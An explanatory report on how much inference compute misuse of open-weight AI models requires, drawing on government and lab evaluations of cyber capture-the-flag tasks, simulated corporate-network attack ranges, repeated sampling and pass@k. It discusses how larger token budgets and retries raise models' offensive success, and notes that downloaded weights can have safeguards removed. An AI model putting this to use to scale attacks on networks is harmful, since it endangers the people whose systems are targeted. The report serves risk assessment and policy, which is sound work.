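# How much inference compute misuse of open-weight AI models requires

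## Inference compute, training compute and open-weight models

Training compute is the total computation a developer uses to create an AI model, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs it. Engineers count both in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one addition or one multiplication.

When a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer decides who may run it and can watch what they do. Some developers publish their models instead. This section covers how much computation a user needs to cause harm with a public model, such as by breaking into a computer network, and whether rules based on training compute cover the models that matter. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and puts extra duties on its provider. Erben,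 Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend using such thresholds to identify the most advanced models. They also warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models perform better when they use more computation at the time of use.

### Tokens, parameters and published weights

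A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to predict the next token from the text so far. In a "dense" model, every parameter is used to process every token. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which most parameters sit in separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters and 256 experts, but only 40 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). The active count indicates roughly how much arithmetic the model does per token, but the user's machine still needs enough memory to hold all 744 billion parameters.

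An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed-weight model is available only through its developer or the developer's partners. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) therefore calls such releases irreversible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the files and their risks cross borders.

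*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that the developer of a closed model can monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards as weaknesses appear and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses these options. AISI also lists benefits of open release, including private hosting that sends no data back to the provider and safety research that needs access to the weights. It notes that users of an open-weight model pay only for the compute to run it. Inference compute is worth measuring because it is one of the few constraints on misuse that remain after release, along with skill, time and access to a target.

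### Two formulas

Two approximations cover most of the arithmetic. Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Inference takes 2operations per active parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition, in what is called a forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so training takes about 6 operations per active parameter for each token.

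The rule is old for the field but still in use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to dense models, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) applies it to mixtures of experts by using the active parameter count instead of the full count. The rule also matches a European Commission example reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which is 6 times the product of those two numbers.

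Z.ai trained the base version of GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens. With 40 billion active parameters, the sums are:

- Training: 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- One run of 100 million tokens: 2 × 40 billion × 100 million = 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The run takes roughly a millionth of the computation that training took, and about 855,000 such runs would match the training total. The ratio of run to training computation is the number of tokens in the run divided by three times the number of training tokens. It does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model trained on the same amount of text would give the same ratio.

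A run of 100 million tokens is already long. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent (a model working through a task over many steps) needs roughly thousands of tokens for a cyber or software task that a skilled person could finish in a minute, millions for one that would take an hour, and billions for one that would take weeks. Even a billion-token run would use only about 1/85,000 of GLM-5's training compute.

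The run needs only a millionth of the computation because someone else has already trained the model. That amount would not be enough to develop the same ability from scratch. Once the weights are published, later users can run the model without repeating the training. Training compute also stays the same whether people run the finished model once or a billion times.

### What the estimate leaves out

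The formulas ignore attention, the operation that relates each new token to the tokens before it. That was reasonable in 2020. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used contexts of 1,024 tokens (the context is all the text the model has in front of it at one time), and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, put attention at typically under 10% of total compute for the models it covered. But attention takes more compute as the context grows. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues described, attention takes as much compute as the formula counts once the context, in tokens, is twelve times the model's width, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the model. For a model 5,000 numbers wide, that happens at 60,000 tokens. Agents use much longer contexts. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) logged ten weeks of one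 engineer's work with a coding agent, and a typical request had a context of about 154,000 tokens.

Developers have been working to reduce this computation. GLM-5 uses "sparse" attention, which picks out the earlier tokens that matter most and skips the others. According to its report, this reduces attention computation on long texts by 1.5 to 2 times. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, reports that a further change in GLM-5.2 cuts the total arithmetic per token by 2.9 times at a context of one million tokens. If so, the formula leaves out at least about two thirds of the arithmetic a model without that change does at that length. The estimate for a very long context could therefore be several times too low. Even a tenfold error would only raise the 100-million-token run from a millionth of training compute to a hundred-thousandth.

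The omissions on the training side push the ratio the other way. The 28.5 trillion tokens cover only the base model. Z.ai then put GLM-5 through fine-tuning on example answers and three stages of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning includes a good deal of inference because the model generates its own attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts one forward pass to write each attempt, another for a reference model to compute that attempt's probability, and the usual training compute. By the formulas above, the total is 2 + 2 + 6, or about 10 FLOP per active parameter for each token of an attempt.

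The figure also excludes the experiments that came before the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took about 12% of what Z.ai spent on research compute. Their data cover the year to mid-2025, before GLM-5, and measure spending instead of FLOP, so the 12% can't be used directly to calculate GLM-5's total development compute. Still, 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is best read as a lower bound on that total.

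### Why a token is not a fixed unit of cost

An agent scaffold is the software that lets a model use tools, see the results and continue over many steps. At each step the scaffold typically sends the model the whole history again, so a file opened at step 3 adds to the token count of every later step. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software problems. They found that agents used over a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code, and that input tokens, not output tokens, drove the cost.

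Servers use less compute on re-sent text than on new text because they cache the intermediate results of the first reading. Of the 993 million tokens that Vartziotis and colleagues logged, 94.8% were cached re-reads, 4.9% were new input being written to the cache, and 0.36% were output. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a company where 99.3% of 15.3 billion input tokens came from the cache.

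If a 100-million-token run had the same mix of cached and new tokens as the engineer's sessions, only about 5 million tokens would go through the full forward pass. That would take 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a twentieth of the earlier GLM-5 figure. Attention over the cached text would add a non-negligible amount of compute. For a typical request, Vartziotis and colleagues estimated that re-reading the cached tokens took 3.7 watt-hours, while processing them afresh would have added 9.3. These are modelled values, and nobody has checked the model against metered energy for contexts this long.

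Two runs of 100 million tokens can differ greatly in cost, and some testers no longer count raw tokens. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, uses weighted tokens. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) counts output tokens at 100%, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. Total input includes unique input, so new text counts at 25% (23% plus 2%) the first time it is sent and at 2% each time the scaffold resends it.

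Market prices follow the same pattern, but the numbers differ. The table compares CAISI's weights with price ratios from *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) and *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026), counting one output token as 100%.

| Weights or prices | New input | Re-read input | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's weighted tokens | 25% | 2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 17% | 1.7% | *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* |
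| Opus 4.6 (closed) | 20% | 2% | *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* |
| GLM | 30% | 6% | *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* |
| DeepSeek | 33% | 1.1% | *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* |
| Qwen | 32% | 3.4% | *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* |

Re-read text dominates agent runs, and its relative price differs more than fivefold between DeepSeek and GLM. Using a single set of price weights for all models will therefore bias comparisons in favour of some models and against others.

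The weighting also makes budgets hard to compare across testers. CAISI allowed up to 1 million weighted tokens per task on its security puzzles. With the mix of tokens in the engineer's sessions, that would equal about 29 million raw tokens. Shorter sessions involve less re-reading, so the raw count is probably lower for many cyber tasks, but a budget of "1 million" in one report can still be larger than "2.5 million" in another.

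Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. Bai and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed one, each used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same problems. The gap remained on the problems that every model solved.

### Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges

Much of the public evidence on inference compute and cyber misuse comes from two kinds of test. One is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string, the "flag". Success is easy to check because the string is either right or wrong. CAISI draws its puzzles from a set of 285 difficult ones on an Arizona State University teaching platform. AISI has a comparable suite of narrow tasks, graded from "technical non-expert" (such as a data analyst) to "expert". It used 70 of them to compare open and closed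 models, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent has to carry an attack through many linked steps. The range AISI reports on most fully, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete them. Testers record how many steps the agent completes within a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Unlike a puzzle, a range tests whether a model can keep a long plan going. AISI's ranges are still easier than a well-defended real network because they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

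Both agencies tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai lists at the same size as GLM-5, so the inference formula gives the same compute per token for both models. An attempt at a narrow task that used its full token allowance would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a full range run would take forty times that.

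## What a larger token budget adds to a single attempt

AISI normally stops an agent after 2.5 million tokens on a narrow cyber task. If the agent hasn't found the flag by then, the attempt counts as a failure, even if it was making progress. Testers set limits like this to keep evaluations affordable and comparable. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the exact limit rarely changed the results until late 2025. Many models got stuck early because they lost track of earlier steps, could not recover from errors or could not plan over a long task, so a larger budget mostly added cost.

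### The AISI and Irregular study

AISI published that report in March 2026 with Irregular, a firm that tests what AI models can do in offensive security. Each organisation tested frontier models on some of its own private cyber tasks. Some of the models were released before November 2025 and some during that month. Private tasks give more reliable results than public ones because a model's training data may include a public task and its solution.

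AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times its usual limit. Irregular limited turns instead of tokens, allowing 1,000. Both used software that condensed the agent's earlier work so a run could continue after the model's context filled up.

The recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. Older models also benefited, but less. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million, already four times AISI's usual limit, would have recorded those tasks as unsolvable for the models.

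The runs were cheap. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's average cost per run was under $1 for its easier challenges, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and close to $100 for a few of the hardest. Evaluations become expensive because testers need to run many tasks several times each, an expense that someone with a single task would not have.

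AISI could not precisely separate how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them, although its comparison of models under the same type of scaffold suggests that the ability to use a long budget depends on the model. Irregular's earlier *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that success on the hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Those figures average over several models, and the scaffolds changed over the period, so they show that agents improved but not what a larger budget contributed.

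### Log-linear scaling

AISI found that success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each time the budget doubled, the success rate went up by about the same number of percentage points. As a formula:

- Success rate at budget T ≈ success rate at budget T₀ + b × log₂(T / T₀)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained per doubling of the token budget. The table shows a hypothetical model that solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per doubling.

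| Token budget (invented) | Success rate | Extra tokens for the last 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | |
| 2 million | 25% | 1 million |
| 4 million | 30% | 2 million |
| 8 million | 35% | 4 million |
| 16 million | 40% | 8 million |
| 32 million | 45% | 16 million |
| 64 million | 50% | 32 million |

For this imaginary model, going from 20% to 25% takes 1 million extra tokens, and going from 45% to 50% takes 32 million. If the pattern held, the model would need about 65 billion tokens per attempt to solve everything.

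AISI's report gives a hypothetical example of how a larger token budget could take a model past a risk threshold. A model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is an average gain of a little over 5 percentage points per doubling, since 50 million is about 4.6 doublings of 2 million.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how AISI draws these curves. Its cyber data cover ten closed models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs of each task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. The agent learned whether it had succeeded but received no hints about partial progress. The researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it succeeded, and the curve shows the share of runs that succeeded within each budget up to the limit. One long run therefore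 also supplies the result for every smaller budget, and the curve can never fall. The token counts include input, output and reasoning, and re-sent text is counted every time.

### Why success rises with the logarithm

A rising curve does not necessarily show that a model solves the same problem better when it thinks for longer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that inference spending can grow. Models may be completing larger tasks, which would also have cost more to give to a person, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second means spending more to get the same work done.

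AISI's data suggest that task size explains much of the effect. *More compute, more capability* took the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, and compared its token count with the time a skilled person would need. Token use followed a power law in that time with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

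If a test suite contains tasks of widely different lengths, each doubling of the token budget lets the model complete another group of longer tasks. That alone can produce a roughly straight line when scores are plotted against the logarithm of the budget. The slope therefore depends on the suite as much as on the model. Scores on a suite of ten-minute puzzles would level off early, while scores on a suite of week-long projects would hardly rise until the budget was very large.

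The average over a suite of tasks can overstate or understate how much a larger budget helps with an attacker's particular task. A larger budget helps little on a task that the model can finish in 100,000 tokens, but it can determine whether the model completes a long one. For example, no model completed "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

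Partial progress on ranges rises more smoothly as the budget grows. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, another AISI study, compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 on "The Last Ones" and on a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. Performance rose log-linearly with the token budget, and going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%. According to the study, the operator needs no specific technical sophistication to obtain these gains. This matters for misuse because some other ways of improving an agent take skill.

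### Time horizons

The effect of a token budget can also be expressed as a change in the model's time horizon, which measures how long a task the model can handle in human working time. Testers estimate how long an expert would need for each task, run the model on all of them, and fit a curve of success rate against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a three-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert three hours, though the model itself may finish them much faster.

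The fitted curve is usually a logistic one, which can be written in terms of the odds of success:

- Odds of success = (H / t)ᵏ

H is the 50% horizon, t is the time an expert needs, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that H is three hours and k is 1. The model then has a 75% chance of success (odds of 3 to 1) on a one-hour task and a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) on a twelve-hour task. Its chance reaches 80% only on tasks of 45 minutes or less. The same model's 80% horizon will therefore be much shorter than its 50% horizon, so horizons at different success levels are not comparable.

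METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, developed the approach for software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research group, applied it to offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study covered 291 tasks and gave models 2 million tokens for each. GPT-5.3 Codex, a closed model from OpenAI, had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. Lyptus then reran the failed tasks with 10 million tokens, and the estimate rose to 10.5 hours.

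Increasing the token budget fivefold raised the horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which is a large change. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes Lyptus's estimate that horizons have doubled every 5.7 months among frontier models released since 2024. At that rate, the same gain from new releases would take about ten months.

Some of the increase may come from the second try rather than the larger budget, though, because only the failed tasks were rerun. If each try at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, a second try at the old budget would raise the success rate to 75%. If the model always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half, a second try at the old budget would add nothing. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so 10.5 hours probably overestimates what the larger budget would achieve in one attempt. A clean comparison would rerun the successes as well,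 or give the failures a second try at 2 million tokens.

The test set-up can matter even more than this. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), which describes the earlier work behind the Lyptus study, put the best models' 50% horizon at six minutes in June 2025, with a doubling time of about five months. Three hours is about thirty times longer, while eight months of doubling at that pace would give only a threefold rise. The models surely improved, but the tests had also changed. The earlier ones gave each model a single shot, which Peters lists as a limitation.

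AISI prefers an 80% success threshold for time horizons. Its standard estimates in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* use a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI says understates what frontier models can do. In *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and the estimate for the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

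| Estimate | Success level | Token budget | Time horizon | Budget multiplied by | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, GPT-5.3 Codex (failures rerun) | 50% | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 5 | 3.4 |
| AISI, one recent model | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | about 40 minutes to 4 hours | 20 | 6 |
| AISI, current frontier | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | about 2 to 14 hours | 20 | 7 |

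In every row, the horizon grew by a smaller factor than the budget did. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, AISI's power law would predict that twenty times the budget allows tasks at least twenty times as long. The horizon actually grew six- or sevenfold, so models must also fail on long tasks for reasons that more tokens do not fix.

The 14-hour figure needs particular caution. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave 12 hours as the length of the longest task in the suite, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and few of those had timings from real experts. The suite is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. Within 2.5 million tokens, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved all six of the long tasks on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, so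 a larger budget could add almost nothing to these models' results on those tasks.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. Among models released in the past year, AISI's fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more cyber tasks, solved them more consistently and used fewer output tokens when they succeeded. A task that needs a large budget today may therefore need a smaller one with a later model.

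### Where the gains run out

McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, but the threshold for "still improving" was low. A model met it if its success rate rose between half the budget and the full budget by the equivalent of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which is 0.3 points for that doubling. Each model had 355 runs (five on each of 71 tasks), so two successes between 25 million and 50 million tokens were enough. The finding rules out a completely flat curve, but it is consistent with returns that have become very small, especially for the older models.

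In the same test on "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low point, probably because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview, the newest, had levelled off near the top, with few steps left.

Small samples limit all of these results. AISI says that its curves and plateaus could shift with more data and that it has too few runs to estimate true success rates precisely. If the joint study used about as many tasks as McFadyen and colleagues did, the 8% that needed more than 10 million tokens would be only five or six tasks.

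It is also unclear how far the pattern extends beyond cyber tasks. AISI and Irregular caution in their report that METR's results may not show the same continued scaling for all software tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real software engineering problems, evaluators already allow up to about 16 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Scores on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, rose 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens. That small gain doesn't show that scores had leveled off, because the budget grew by only about 37% and all six models were still improving at the limit.

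Larger token budgets barely improved answers to medical questions, with the average HealthBench score rising by 0.3 points between 16,000 tokens and 10 million. According to AISI, this is because extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. Many cyber tasks provide plenty of feedback, so they are well suited to larger budgets.

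*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found diminishing returns from longer runs, and a plateau past some number of tokens, in every release period it examined. AISI's logarithmic curves also imply diminishing returns, but not a plateau. AISI has not tested most models at budgets large enough to show whether returns eventually plateau.

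Past some budget, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular saw this in the cost per success (the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded), which fell as budgets grew and then began to rise.

### Open-weight models on long budgets

All ten models in the capture-the-flag data are closed, and so is the one Lyptus reran. The results apply to open-weight misuse only if open-weight models can use large token budgets about as well as closed models do. There is less evidence for this, and it differs between short and long tasks.

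On narrow tasks, open-weight models seem to keep up with closed models of similar ability as the token budget grows. In its comparison of open and closed models, AISI matched GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, at 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI reports in a footnote that the matches stayed the same at 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 tasks. If the open models had been much worse at using the extra tokens, they would have fallen behind. The footnote gives no success rates, so there could still be a modest difference.

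The long range is less favourable to open-weight models. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of "The Last Ones" with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, but it made little further progress with the rest of its 100 million tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, an older and less capable closed model. AISI could not tell whether the open models lacked the cyber skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A missing skill might hold a model back at one point in one range, but trouble with long plans would limit it on almost any large task. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges.

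Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 on average within 100 million tokens, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had done so in six or seven out of ten.

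At least one open-weight model can carry out a complete attack on a small, undefended network with a budget of 100 million tokens, though not reliably. It succeeded in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from well under 10% to well over 30%. The best closed models still perform much better.

Results on defensive tasks are consistent with those on AISI's narrow tasks. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala et al., 2026) tested 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on 50 tasks in which an agent reads a report about an intrusion and writes a rule to detect it. At the benchmark's standard limit of 70 agent messages per task, the best open and closed models scored about the same. With up to 300 messages, the two highest scores came from open-weight models, GLM-5.3-flash (0.74) and Kimi K3 (0.72), just ahead of the closed Grok 4.6 (0.71). This ranking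 is uncertain, because a separate run of GLM-5.3-flash, made entirely under the 300-message limit, scored 0.70.

Part of the improvement comes from the scoring. An agent that hits the message limit gets zero for the entire task, even for the parts it completed. DeepSeek-v4-flash ran out of messages on 12 of the 50 tasks at the standard limit and on none with a limit of 250, and its score rose from 0.51 to 0.62. Garg and colleagues therefore show that tight limits can hide what open-weight models can do, but their tasks are too short and too different in aim to show that these models can keep up an attack for 100 million tokens.

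### A research discovery at the expensive end

Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges have solutions built in by their designers. Searching for an unknown weakness can take far more compute. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

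The work on HAWK took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices, about ten thousand times the average cost of an AISI run at 50 million tokens. But the two are different kinds of work, because several copies of the model worked on HAWK together with occasional guidance from the researcher, so it was not a single uninterrupted attempt. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but did not specialize in the relevant branch of cryptography.

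Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the larger versions remain impractical to break, so the discovery put no existing system at risk. It also came from a closed model that was among the strongest available, so it doesn't show that spending $100,000 on an open-weight model would produce a comparable result.

Anthropic spent about the same amount on a second result, an improved attack on a weakened version of the encryption standard AES. The model wrote a billion output tokens over about a week. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct, so the model is only part of the total cost of a discovery like this. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because they could run it from start to finish.

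Longer runs don't automatically lead to discoveries like these. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a benchmark that Anthropic built with academic partners, tests whether models can break cryptographic schemes. When Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, had sixteen hours per task instead of two, its successes on the first tier of tasks rose from 42 to 47 out of 49. It also broke more schemes on harder tasks, mostly ones that had been deliberately weakened for the benchmark. The additional breaks of full-strength schemes mostly exploited programming errors, not weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. *CryptanalysisBench* concludes that the extra time allowed the model to build and run attacks but did not give it new cryptanalytic ability.

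## What repeated attempts add, and when they stop helping

A user can put the extra tokens into several separate attempts at the same task instead of one longer run. Language model output is partly random, so two attempts from the same starting point can go differently. Running a model several times and keeping any success is called repeated sampling. It takes very little compute compared with training. The inference formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a hundred full-length attempts at one of AISI's narrow tasks with GLM-5, or roughly three millionths of that model's training compute.

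### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

- Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

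If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that twenty attempts all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@20) is about 64%. It takes 14 attempts to get a better-than-even chance and 59 to reach 95%.

Most published success rates average over many tasks and don't give p for any one of them. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) ran four models 100 times each against one deliberately vulnerable test system. The models fully succeeded in 25, 56, 61 and 85 runs. Qwen2.5-Coder, a 14-billion-parameter open-weight model running on local hardware, had the lowest count. If its attempts were independent, a 25% success rate would give a 76% chance of at least one success in five attempts.

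The weaknesses in the test system were simple and all four models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to success on real networks. They do show how much the results of identical attempts can vary, sometimes for reasons other than the model. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 61 runs, and outages at its provider cut short the other 39.

### Averages over mixed tasks

The formula applies to a single task, and applying it to an average over many tasks can produce large errors. Suppose a model solves 5% of a test suite on the first attempt. It might have a 5% chance on every task, or it might always solve one task in twenty and never solve the other nineteen. In the second case, the model still solves only 5% of the suite after twenty attempts at each task.

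| Invented test suite | Solved with 1 attempt | With 20 attempts | With 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| 10% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| Certain success on one task in twenty, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Putting a suite's average success rate into the formula gives the highest pass@k possible for that average. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the actual pass@k is lower, because some of the extra attempts go to tasks the model would have solved anyway and others go to tasks it can't solve at all.

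The spread also explains why gains slow down. On a task with a 5% chance of success per attempt, every 13 or 14 further attempts halve the chance of having no success. In a mixture of tasks, the easy ones are soon solved and the hard ones remain. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the number of tasks with per-attempt success chance p follows a power law as p approaches zero, the share still unsolved after a large number of attempts k falls in proportion to k^−α, where α depends on how many very hard tasks there are. Halving the unsolved share then takes 2^(1/α) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if α is 1 and four times as many if α is 0.5.

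*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) adds that a model may have no chance of succeeding at some tasks (p = 0). More attempts always help when p is above zero, but no number of attempts helps with these tasks.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, fitted smooth curves to the share of tasks solved as attempts increased. Its data include 10,000 attempts by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, at each of 140 programming-contest problems. Singh and Singh (2026) reanalysed these data in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. By their figures, 1,000 attempts per problem would solve about 29% of the problems, and the full 10,000 solved 38%, leaving 87 unsolved. The model might still be able to solve some of those 87, since zero successes in 10,000 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.03% per attempt.

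Few evaluations make nearly that many attempts. Testers usually run each task a fixed number of times and estimate pass@k from the results. For example, if a model succeeds in 2 of 10 runs, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

This method works only when k is no larger than the number of runs. Singh and Singh prove that for larger k, the distribution of success counts is generally consistent with a range of pass@k values, and that adding tasks does not remove this range. For example, sixteen attempts can hardly distinguish a task with a 1-in-500 chance of success per attempt from an impossible one, because the first will usually show no successes either. Yet a thousand attempts would have an 86% chance of solving the first task.

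In four cases that Singh and Singh examined, the results of 16 attempts per task left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by a factor of 1.5 to more than 2,600. If a test uses only ten or twenty attempts, a forecast of what an attacker could do with thousands therefore depends heavily on the shape of curve the forecaster assumes.

### Verifiers

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt works, but the user also has to know which attempt worked. A verifier is anything that reliably shows whether an attempt has succeeded. In a capture-the-flag task, the hidden string is a perfect verifier.

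*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that offensive cyber tasks are unusually well suited to repeated sampling because success is usually obvious, for example when someone gains access they should not have. The paper's claim that such tasks "inherently have perfect verifiers" is true of its benchmarks but too strong in general. For example, Anthropic's researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the attack on weakened AES.

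When successes are rare, a verifier that makes even occasional mistakes can undo most of the benefit of repeated attempts. Suppose a task has a 1% success rate, and the verifier accepts every real success but also 2% of failures. Out of 10,000 attempts, it would accept 100 successes and 198 failures. Only about a third of the accepted results would be real successes, and running more attempts would not improve that share.

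### Resettable and non-resettable environments

Independent retries also need a target that returns to its original state after each failure. Wei and colleagues call such environments "non-stateful". A program file on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful because a failed analysis leaves it unchanged. A "stateful" environment keeps a record of what has happened. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful because early failures change what later attempts can achieve.

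Capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges are designed to be reset so that every run starts from the same point and the results are comparable. A high pass@k in these tests therefore depends both on the model sometimes succeeding and on its being able to keep trying, which a live system may not allow.

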